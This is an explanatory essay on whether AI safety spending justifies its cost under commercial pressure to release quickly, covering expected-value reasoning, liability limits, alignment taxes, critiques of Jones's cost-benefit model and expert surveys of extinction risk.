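# Is AI safety spending worth its cost when developers are under pressure to release quickly?

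## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety spending is the money, staff time and compute that go into making AI systems less likely to cause harm. Compute is the computing capacity needed to train, study and run AI models. Much of this spending happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies also compete for customers and capital, and a company that tests a model for an extra month sells it a month later. Deployment pressure means the commercial and competitive reasons to release sooner. People disagree about whether safety spending is worth its cost under that pressure, partly because they mean different things by "worth" and "cost".

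The case for safety spending often starts with its low cost. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, put a good set of pre-release tests at about $235,000, or 0.12 per cent of the estimated $191 million it cost to train Google's Gemini model. Her opponents argued that mandatory testing would slow American companies down and help China. She answered that no rich company chasing market share would slow down over so small a sum. The usual reply is that the tests may be cheap but the delay is expensive, because a developer spends weeks waiting for results and fixing the problems they reveal, and a rival may take its customers in that time.

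### The calculation

In its simplest form the case is an inequality. Spend the money if

Δp × L > C

where C is the cost of the safety measure, L is the loss a serious failure would cause, and Δp is the amount by which the measure lowers the probability of that failure. The left-hand side is a difference in expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a measure takes the chance of losing $1,000 from 3 per cent to 2 per cent, it is worth $10 in expectation, and a buyer who can get it for $5 should take it.

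L and C have to be in the same unit, which is awkward when the loss consists of deaths. Economists use the value of a statistical life, the sum a population will pay for small risk reductions that together save one expected life. American policymakers set it at around $10 million. Jones (2025) uses that figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* to calculate that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to one person, more than a year of US output per head. The existential risk in his title is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss, so his estimates of optimal spending are large.

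The inequality also assumes that someone can estimate Δp. Insurers can use records of past house fires to estimate risk, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. The Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), a lecture on the economics of human extinction, grants that this makes expected value harder to apply, but argues for keeping cost–benefit analysis because without it there is no disciplined way to account for the size of the loss. That seems right, as long as readers don't treat the result as a measurement.

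### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending covers testing, safeguards, security and research. Testing includes the work of red teams, who try to misuse a model before its public release. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to prevent harmful uses of a released model. Security protects the model itself from theft. Research includes alignment research, which aims to make systems pursue what people intend, and interpretability, which aims to explain what happens inside them. The Australian Treasury lecture gives a similar list under the name "defensive capacity", but adds institutions willing to slow deployment when warning signs appear, which no safety budget would show.

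Safety work is hard to separate from capability research, which is meant to make models more capable. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, can make it less likely to give dangerous advice, and it also makes a product that people will pay for. A developer can therefore honestly report a large or small safety budget, depending on how much of this work it counts as safety. The relevant figure for the inequality is what the developer spends beyond what it would have spent anyway to make the model sell.

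A safety tax is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that comes with making a system safer. It is more often called an "alignment tax", and EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry treats the two terms as synonyms. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates performance taxes (the model does worse than an unaligned version would), development taxes (researcher time, compute and payment for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes (the time needed to make a newly trained model aligned enough to release). Safety spending corresponds roughly to the development tax. A company could therefore have a tiny safety budget and still face a heavy safety tax in lost time or performance. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, knew of no mathematical definition of this popular term, so claims that the tax is "high" or "low" need to be clarified before anyone can compare them.

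Delay cost is the loss from training or releasing a model later. The developer loses revenue and market position, and society gets the model's benefits later. These losses are separate, so showing how large one is does not establish the size of the other.

### One programme, two answers

Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and lowers the probability of a $10 trillion loss by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The expected benefit is one thousandth of $10 trillion, or $10 billion, which leaves society with an expected net gain of $9 billion. A $10 trillion loss is a catastrophe well short of extinction. It equals a million deaths valued at $10 million each, and *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion.

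The programme is worth less to the developer's shareholders than the $1 billion they would pay for it. The developer is worth $100 billion. If the disaster happens and the courts hold the developer responsible for all $10 trillion of damage, it goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose their $100 billion, and the remaining $9.9 trillion goes unpaid. The programme lowers the chance of that bankruptcy by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $0.1 billion to the shareholders.

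Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than their stake. Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for a party that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that such a firm has less at stake than the law assumes, and so has too little reason to take care. Friedman notes that the shortfall falls on the victims. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who makes the decision, and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil regards this externality as the core policy problem of frontier AI.

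The developer's value of $100 billion is assumed, and the result changes for a larger developer. The programme breaks even for a firm worth $1 trillion. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, or $1.5 trillion including stock options and restricted stock, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

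| | Society | Developer worth $100 billion | Developer worth $1.1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most it can lose | $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Expected gain | $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Cost | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Net | +$9 billion | −$0.9 billion | +$0.1 billion |

The larger firm barely passes. It would turn down the same protection at $2 billion, although society should be willing to pay up to $10 billion for it. Growth narrows the gap between the two tests, but most of the gap remains.

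The all-or-nothing programme exaggerates the gap between what a company would spend on safety and what society would want it to spend, because real developers choose how much safety to buy and the first dollars usually do the most good. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, imagines a 1-in-10,000 chance of $5 trillion in damage and a company that fails once it owes $400 billion. Eliminating that risk is worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the company. With diminishing returns in the model, the company would choose to spend $13.3 million and society would want it to spend $35.2 million, so a twelvefold difference in stakes produces a less than threefold difference in spending. The exact figures depend on the curve Baker picked, but the gap shrinks somewhat whenever returns diminish.

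Trout doubts that the ceiling matters much at $20 billion, which Trout takes as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Trout finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that sum and that several start-ups probably could not. The simple model also leaves out future profits and everything that founders care about besides money. Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident, and concludes that other distortions, including competition, probably matter more. This is persuasive for a loss of $20 billion, but less reassuring about a firm's incentives when the loss is $10 trillion, which no developer could pay.

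Customers can stop buying a product that hurts them, so Trout expects markets to do more to prevent accidents that injure buyers than accidents that injure strangers. Wilson makes a related point about aviation and food, where testing keeps people buying. A developer may therefore recover part of its safety spending through sales, most plausibly when the people in danger are its customers. But the worst scenarios, such as an engineered pandemic, would mostly harm people who aren't customers.

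### Adding the cost of delay

If the programme also delays a model's release, society bears the programme's budget, C, plus whatever it loses by waiting, D. The programme is then worth its cost to society only if Δp × L > C + D. With Δp × L at $10 billion and C at $1 billion, it is no longer worth it once the delay costs society more than $9 billion.

Delaying a valuable product can quickly use up the $9 billion margin, even though it looks comfortable beside a $1 billion budget. Gilson (2026), reporting on Jones's work for Stanford's business school, puts 1 per cent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. If a new model raised American output by 1 per cent over what existing models allow, eleven days of waiting would use up the $9 billion. If it raised output by a tenth of 1 per cent, that would take three and a half months.

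The threshold also depends on the programme's effect. A programme that lowered the probability by one percentage point would justify up to $99 billion in delay costs. One that lowered it by a hundredth of a percentage point would break even only if it caused no delay.

The developer's own delay cost needs a separate estimate. Khaleej Times reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up $10 billion in a month. If a late release postponed an increase of that size by one month, the company would forgo about $0.8 billion of revenue, nearly the whole budget of the imaginary programme. But some customers who cannot buy the company's new model will buy a rival's, and that part of the revenue is not lost to the economy. A developer's loss, even a large one, is therefore weak evidence of what delay costs everyone else.

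### Two ways pressure could undermine the case

Pressure to release quickly may be a sign that the calculation left out a real cost. If D exceeds $9 billion in the example, the programme is not worth its cost, and a developer that skips it makes the right decision for society, whatever its motives.

Or the pressure may leave the calculation sound but stop anyone from acting on it. A safety programme that would benefit society may not happen, even if everyone involved agrees on the benefit, because the firm that must pay for it would lose. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* explains how even people who dread extinction can end up adding to the risk. A small increase in the risk may harm them less than they personally gain from causing it, and holding back prevents less harm if others would take the risk anyway. According to Gilson, Jones describes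 the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma of this sort.

Developers acknowledge the pressure to release quickly. *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that rivals who built models faster might pull ahead, and that the technology might advance faster than the company could make it safe and secure. Prospectuses list many risks, so the warning does not prove that anyone cut corners. It also does not show whether a slower pace would have been better for society.

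The right response depends on whether safety work is a net loss to society or only to the developer. According to the EA Forum entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to pay the alignment tax and reducing it. If delay harms society more than the added safety helps, persuading developers to pay the tax would make things worse, and it makes more sense to look for faster tests and cheaper safeguards. If the work benefits society overall but loses the firm money, liability, subsidies or a rule that binds competitors equally may help by changing who pays. A company's lost revenue is therefore good evidence that it is tempted to skip safety work, but weak evidence that the work was not worth doing.

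### Why a low price proves little

Wilson's figure of $235,000 shows that C can be small, but it doesn't measure Δp. If Δp is zero, multiplying it by $10 trillion still gives zero, so the argument also needs some mitigation effectiveness, which is the amount by which a given sum of safety spending lowers the probability of harm.

Tests that cost about $250,000 pay for themselves if they lower the probability of a $10 trillion loss by about 1 in 40 million. But nobody can tell an effect that small from no effect, and the same reasoning would justify any inexpensive measure labeled "safety", even one that does nothing. Gilson reports that when Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending was zero in about a third of them, because the risk was negligible or because the efforts did not work.

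A test lowers the probability of harm only if a bad result changes what somebody does, and Wilson herself observed in 2024 that nothing prevented companies from releasing models they had found unsafe. If the developer releases the model anyway, the $235,000 it spent on the test hasn't reduced the risk. If it holds the model back and repairs it, the test has helped reduce the risk, but the total cost now includes the repair and the delay. The $235,000 figure may therefore understate the cost of effective testing.

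### What evidence could settle

Economic models can show how the answer depends on assumptions about risk, loss and effectiveness, but the assumptions have to come from elsewhere. Expert surveys give a range for the probability of disaster, but not for how much spending would reduce it. Models of delay can put limits on D, and models of competition can identify when a firm will skip a precaution it would like every firm to take. For C, the costs of particular safety measures have been measured, and occasionally their effects have been too. Company accounts can show how safety budgets compare with the revenue from a new model. The record of failures can show who has paid for AI harm so far, though those losses were much smaller than $10 trillion. The most direct evidence of how developers behave comes from cases in which one had to choose between addressing a safety concern and meeting a release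 date.

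## Cost-benefit models of how much to spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has the best-known estimate of how much a country should spend to reduce AI's existential risk. In 2024 he asked how much risk faster growth could justify. In a 2025 paper, he takes the development of AI as given and asks how much people alive today should pay to make it safer. He estimates they should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year under most of his assumptions, and about 8 per cent on average. These percentages are too high because the model compares the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of only one year's. The model is still useful for showing what a case for safety spending has to assume.

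### The Covid comparison

Jones starts by comparing AI risk with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. The United States lost about 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid the disease. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones suggests that spending a similar amount to reduce it could be worthwhile.

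Jones relies on this comparison only briefly. The pandemic was short, and he grants that nobody showed 4 per cent to be the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he found that people would have given up 28 per cent of GDP to avoid a disease that killed 0.44 per cent of them. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, adds that people who stayed at home during the pandemic got much of the protection themselves, whereas a country that pays to prevent an AI catastrophe also protects everyone else. People also knew that staying at home worked, but nobody can say that of any AI safety measure with the same confidence.

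### Three factors

The model has one representative person, who divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. After a period of T years, humanity either goes extinct, with probability δ(x), or survives. More spending lowers δ(x). Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, which are worth V, and the factor β discounts that value because it comes later. The person chooses x to maximise

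u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) βV, where c + x = y

and u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings. One more dollar of safety spending costs u′(c), the satisfaction from the last dollar of consumption. It gains −δ′(x)βV, the fall in risk times the value of the life at stake. At the best level of spending the two are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) βV

Multiplying both sides by x, dividing by u′(c)c and writing s for the share of income spent on safety gives Jones's main formula:

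s / (1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV / (u′(c)c)

The first factor, η, is the elasticity of risk with respect to spending, or the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The second is the risk itself. The third is the value of a person's remaining life, expressed as a multiple of consumption.

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from what people accept in exchange for small risks. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies rely on the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay, while European agencies tend to ask people directly. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Jones uses $10 million. At that value, a life is worth about 180 years of consumption, since Americans consume about $56,000 each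 a year.

For the other two factors he picks values that he considers low. He assumes a 1 per cent risk and an elasticity of 0.01, which means that 1 per cent more spending would take the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent. The product is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8 per cent of GDP could be optimal. He calls the elasticity plausible but gives no evidence for it. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York discussed the paper at a conference, and his slides, Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, put two question marks over that number.

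### The risk function

To get beyond the rough estimate, Jones needs a curve that relates spending to risk. He chooses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α sets how quickly that removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones derives α from a more intuitive quantity, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. In his units, income over the whole period of T years equals 1, so a year's GDP is 1/T and α = −T ln(1 − ξ).

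| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove, φ | 0.5 | 0–1 |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates, ξ | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives, T | 10 | 5–20 |
| Rate at which extra consumption loses value, θ | 2 | fixed |
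| Annual discount factor | 0.99 | fixed |
| Weight on future generations | 0 | 0 |

In the baseline, safety spending can remove at most half of the 1 per cent risk. Spending a full year of American GDP, about $29 trillion at Jones's figure of $85,000 a person, would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent.

φ and ξ together make up mitigation effectiveness in this model, and Jones has no data for either. He picks the middle of the possible range and then varies it. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a syndicated New York Times column about the paper, notes that he doesn't suggest how the money might be spent. Without a list of things to buy, it is hard to see how anyone could check what they would achieve.

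### Jones's results

In the baseline case, Jones finds that the best spending level is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
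| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

The amount worth spending can rise or fall as the spending becomes more effective. There is less reason to spend money that does little, but if the money does a lot, the country gets most of the benefit sooner and can stop at 12.5 per cent.

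Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain parameters at random from the ranges above. The best share to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the runs and zero in 33.1 per cent. In fewer than 2 runs in 100 was it above zero but below 1 per cent. A modest safety budget was therefore almost never the best choice in the model, although people cite the paper in support of one.

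### When the best amount is zero

The gap between nothing and a great deal comes from the shape of the risk curve. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar gains less than it costs, that is, when u′(y) > −δ′(0)βV. For Jones's curve, −δ′(0) is αφδ₀. He sets income to 1, which makes u′(y) equal to 1 as well, so the condition for spending nothing becomes

αφδ₀βV < 1

Jones calls φδ₀βV the willingness to pay. It is the value of the lives that the removable part of the risk puts in danger. To calculate it he lowers the value of life from 180 to about 120, because a person of 40 will be 50 when the risk arrives and because of discounting. The baseline willingness to pay is then 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. Since α is roughly ξT, he simplifies the condition to

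ξT × willingness to pay < 1

At the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the left side would fall to 0.6 and the best amount would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1 per cent.

If risk falls exponentially with spending, the curve is steepest at the start, but its slope there is finite. The first billion dollars therefore buys hardly more safety per dollar than the hundredth billion, so either a great many billions are worth spending or none are.

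### Ten years of spending at the price of one

Converting the baseline result to dollars shows that something is wrong with it. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. This lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones values avoiding the entire 1 per cent risk at $100,000, so $134,000 is too much to pay to avoid a third of it.

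The trouble is the units. When Jones works out what the spending achieves, income of 1 means ten years of GDP. When he works out what a life is worth, he counts in single years of consumption. The value of life therefore comes out ten times too large relative to the cost. With both in the same units, the factor T drops out of the condition for spending nothing, which becomes

−ln(1 − ξ) × willingness to pay < 1

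The baseline value is now 0.69 × 0.6, or about 0.4, so the best amount to spend is zero. Lashkari's slides reach the same result with a version of the first-order condition in dollars, in which a person should pay for safety until the last dollar lowers the risk of death by 1 in 10 million. On Jones's baseline curve, even the first dollar per person lowers it by only about 1 in 25 million.

With a ten-year period, correcting the units changes the best spending share as much as dividing the initial risk by ten. Jones's 15.8 per cent is therefore the right share for a 10 per cent risk, and his 8.3 per cent is right for a 5 per cent risk. With the other parameters at their baseline values, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent, which is higher than any risk in his main simulations. For the same reason, the mean of 8.1 per cent is too high, and more than a third of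 the runs should have zero spending.

A second check comes from information security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports Gordon and Loeb's (2002) finding that, under broad assumptions, the best investment in protection never exceeds about 37 per cent (1/e) of the expected loss. To derive this limit for an exponential curve, let W be the removable expected loss, and suppose that spending x removes a fraction 1 − e^(−ax) of it. The net gain, W(1 − e^(−ax)) − x, is greatest when x = ln(aW)/a. Spending as a share of the loss is then ln(aW)/(aW), which can't exceed 1/e. The removable expected loss in Jones's baseline is half a per cent of $10 million, or $50,000 a person, so no exponential curve could justify spending more than about $18,000 a person, which is 2.2 per cent of GDP a year over ten years.

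The rough estimate of 1.8 per cent holds up better when read as a share of one year's consumption, paid once. Multiplying an elasticity of 0.01 by $100,000 gives $1,000 a person. Spread over ten years, that is $100 a person each year, or about $34 billion a year for the United States. This is still far more than the world spent on reducing AI's existential risk in 2024, which DT Next's column estimates at a little over $100 million.

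### What the first dollars buy

Whether a modest safety budget is worthwhile depends on how much the first dollars achieve, and on Jones's curve they achieve little. The curve implies that the first $100 billion would reduce risk by about 0.0012 percentage points. If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $41 billion, less than the amount spent.

Suppose instead that the reduction in risk grows with the square root of spending, but that spending a full year's GDP still lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, as in Jones's baseline. The two curves then differ only in how the reduction builds up as spending rises.

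| Total spending | Benefit on Jones's curve | Benefit on the square-root curve |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.4 billion | $50 billion |
| $100 billion | $41 billion | $500 billion |
| $29 trillion (a year's GDP) | $8.5 trillion | $8.5 trillion |

The first billion dollars of AI safety spending returns less than half its cost on Jones's curve and fifty times its cost on the square-root curve. The square-root curve is infinitely steep at zero, so some spending is always worthwhile, however small the risk. The best total in this example is a little over $600 billion, or about 0.2 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. Nobody would propose spending a year's GDP on AI safety, so the effect of doing so hardly matters. A real budget depends on the returns near zero, where the two curves differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

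There is a case for the steeper curve, because sensible people do the cheapest and most useful work first, and a field that has received little money probably has good projects waiting. But some safety work may be worth nothing until it is nearly complete. Half a method for controlling a dangerous system, for example, may not control it at all. The first dollars then buy less than later ones, and a small budget could fail where a large one would succeed. Diminishing returns seem more likely to me because cheap precautions such as basic security and testing bring benefits early, but that is a judgement about the work and can't be derived from a model.

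Jones later made a smaller claim in his August 2025 slides, calling it "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, which he puts at $100 billion. That sum pays for itself if it lowers the risk to Americans by 0.003 percentage points, or about 1 in 34,000. On his baseline curve, $100 billion lowers the risk by only about 0.0012 points, while on the square-root curve it lowers the risk by five times the amount needed. Neither curve is based on data, so Jones lacks the evidence that even this smaller claim needs about how much the spending would reduce the risk. He told Gilson in January 2026 that he could not name the right amount, only that it was far above current spending.

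Other economic models have the same gap. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, even when the risk is low. They estimate what safety would be worth, but not what it would cost to achieve. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, does model how safety research affects risk. Moving computing capacity from customers to safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 51 per cent in one scenario, and from 25 per cent to 14 per cent in another. Gan presents these as conditional scenarios built from judgements about risk, so they aren't evidence that the research would work that well.

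### A government's cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley add up the cost of measures the US government could fund over a decade and ask whether the package passes the cost-benefit test that agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. The package covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, and they expect it to cost less than $400 billion. They assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

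The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. Lowering the catastrophe's probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7 per cent a year, the highest rate that US agencies use, reduces the benefit to $646 billion. The package still passes the cost-benefit test, and would pass even if it lowered the risk by only 0.062 percentage points.

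Most of these choices count against the package. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of its effect. Using that estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. But even the 0.1-point figure is an assumption. They defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that match ours on all the available evidence, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call that a low bar, and admit that a full defence would need more detail.

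This assumption is much more optimistic than Jones's. On his baseline curve, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost about $9 trillion, more than twenty times the price of Shulman and Thornley's package. The comparison is loose, because their package also addresses pandemics and nuclear war, where governments have a better idea of what to buy. Still, the difference in assumptions explains most of why their package easily passes a cost-benefit test while Jones's baseline, in consistent units, doesn't justify any spending.

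AI safety and governance also account for very little of the package, at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise. Nearly all the rest goes to pandemic measures, which can be assessed against a historical record. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, and the measures would be worth buying for those alone. The AI portion has no such support. To pay for itself under the same conservative assumptions, the $10 billion would have to lower the risk of global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a modest requirement, but the AI portion could fail to meet it even if the package as a whole is worth its cost.

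### Future generations

Cost-benefit arguments about extinction are older than the current interest in AI. Richard Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) and Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) both used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid extinction. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, often give this as the main reason to prevent it.

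Shulman and Thornley think governments should leave the value of future generations out of the calculation, because many people don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if those generations never existed. Counting that loss would also justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove a government that imposed them. Shulman and Thornley object to Matheny's method, which counts future people as beneficiaries but applies a cost-effectiveness threshold that governments designed for present people. Their own package is worth its cost without counting future people. About 80 per cent of the years of life it would save belong to Americans already alive, and the benefit to them is $517 billion, against a cost of $400 billion.

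Jones also gives future generations no weight in his main results. When he adds one generation the size of the present population, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, the value at stake triples and the best share of GDP to spend rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent. In consistent units, the same change raises the baseline from zero to about 2.7 per cent. So on Jones's pessimistic curve, spending is justified only if future people count. Shulman and Thornley can justify spending without counting future people because they expect more safety for the money.

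A high risk of extinction can also weaken the motive to prevent it. Growiec (2025) argues in *The Paradox of Doom* that people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but that extinction would take the children too. People who expect extinction become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. This may help explain why societies spend so little on reducing catastrophic risks, though it doesn't show that the low spending is wise.

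### Is extinction worth the sum of the lives lost?

Every calculation so far values preventing extinction as the sum of the individual lives saved. Chevalier doubts that governments value it that way, and tests this against US spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that the United States spent $3 billion, on a generous count, and lowered the risk of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. Dividing the cost by the expected number of lives saved gives about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model implies.

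At $0.75 million a life, Jones's $100 billion would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 2,500 instead of 1 in 34,000. But the low spending on asteroids could be a mistake. Chevalier suggests that the public may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and cites a survey in which only 9 per cent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Her $0.75 million figure is better evidence of what governments will pay to save a life than of what they should pay. She agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly more in reducing AI risk.

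Lashkari asks the same question about extinction but also considers how people respond to uncertainty. Jones averages over his unknown parameters, whereas people often dislike not knowing the odds and prefer to guard against the worst case. That preference may not justify spending more, because in the worst case the risk could be high and the spending useless. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions the risk figure itself, objecting that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people without considering what it would gain by doing so.

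Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't make AI safety the best use of the money. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) promoted Jones's paper, and a commenter replied that some charities save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life in Jones's model. Impatient_Longtermist answered that Jones was applying the US government's standard for its own citizens. That is a fair reply for a government agency, but a donor who can give anywhere has a harder choice and would need to know how much risk a dollar of safety work removes.

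Who pays also matters, because Jones's representative person bears all the costs and receives all the benefits, and no country is in that position. Chevalier notes that if rich countries pay for safety research, others can benefit without paying, and that if one country restrains its own AI development, others may take more risks to catch up. Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be separated from the pace of development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Jones's model omits any cost from that effect, because income in the model does not depend on how much the country spends on safety.

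## Expert estimates of the probability of disaster

No AI catastrophe has happened, so the only way to estimate the risk is to ask people. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, but uses 1 per cent to be conservative. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting, tend to give lower estimates than AI researchers. The gap is wide enough that whether any spending passes Jones's test can depend on whose estimate is used.

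### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The latest survey, published in September 2026, uses answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, says that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those invited by mistake.

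In the best-known question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

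Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported the previous edition of the survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The median answer to the same question was then 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The median has since doubled, while the mean has risen by only about two points. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when only a few change their minds. This makes the mean a better guide to the change here.

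Seventy-two per cent of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research. The answers don't put a price on that research, so they don't show how much more would be worth funding. Only 34 per cent said that slower AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, while 34 per cent chose faster development and 29 per cent chose the current pace.

### Wording and selection

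Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers a lot. AI Impacts asks some people when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines could do so in every occupation. In the latest survey, the median answer was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the gap. Portfolio also cites a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. That finding is compatible with sizeable estimates of the risk, since a person may give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something else.

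Careful organisations can also misreport their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question asked panellists to guess what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had matched a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert guessed 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress. It corrected the report after a forum user, titotal, objected, according to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

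Nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited did not answer its survey. If they would have averaged 1 per cent, the mean for everyone invited would be below 3 per cent. But nobody knows what they would have said, and their estimates might have been higher than those of the people who answered. Portfolio notes that the survey probably has too few people from frontier developers, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its researchers.

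*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard event, shows an extreme case of selection bias. Before the event, the audience's median estimate was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The question was slightly different and more than two years had passed, but people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are clearly not representative of other groups.

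Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates ranging from 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 0.01 per cent, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. Some are estimates of the probability of extinction and others of permanent loss of control, so even these aren't directly comparable.

### Superforecasters and experts

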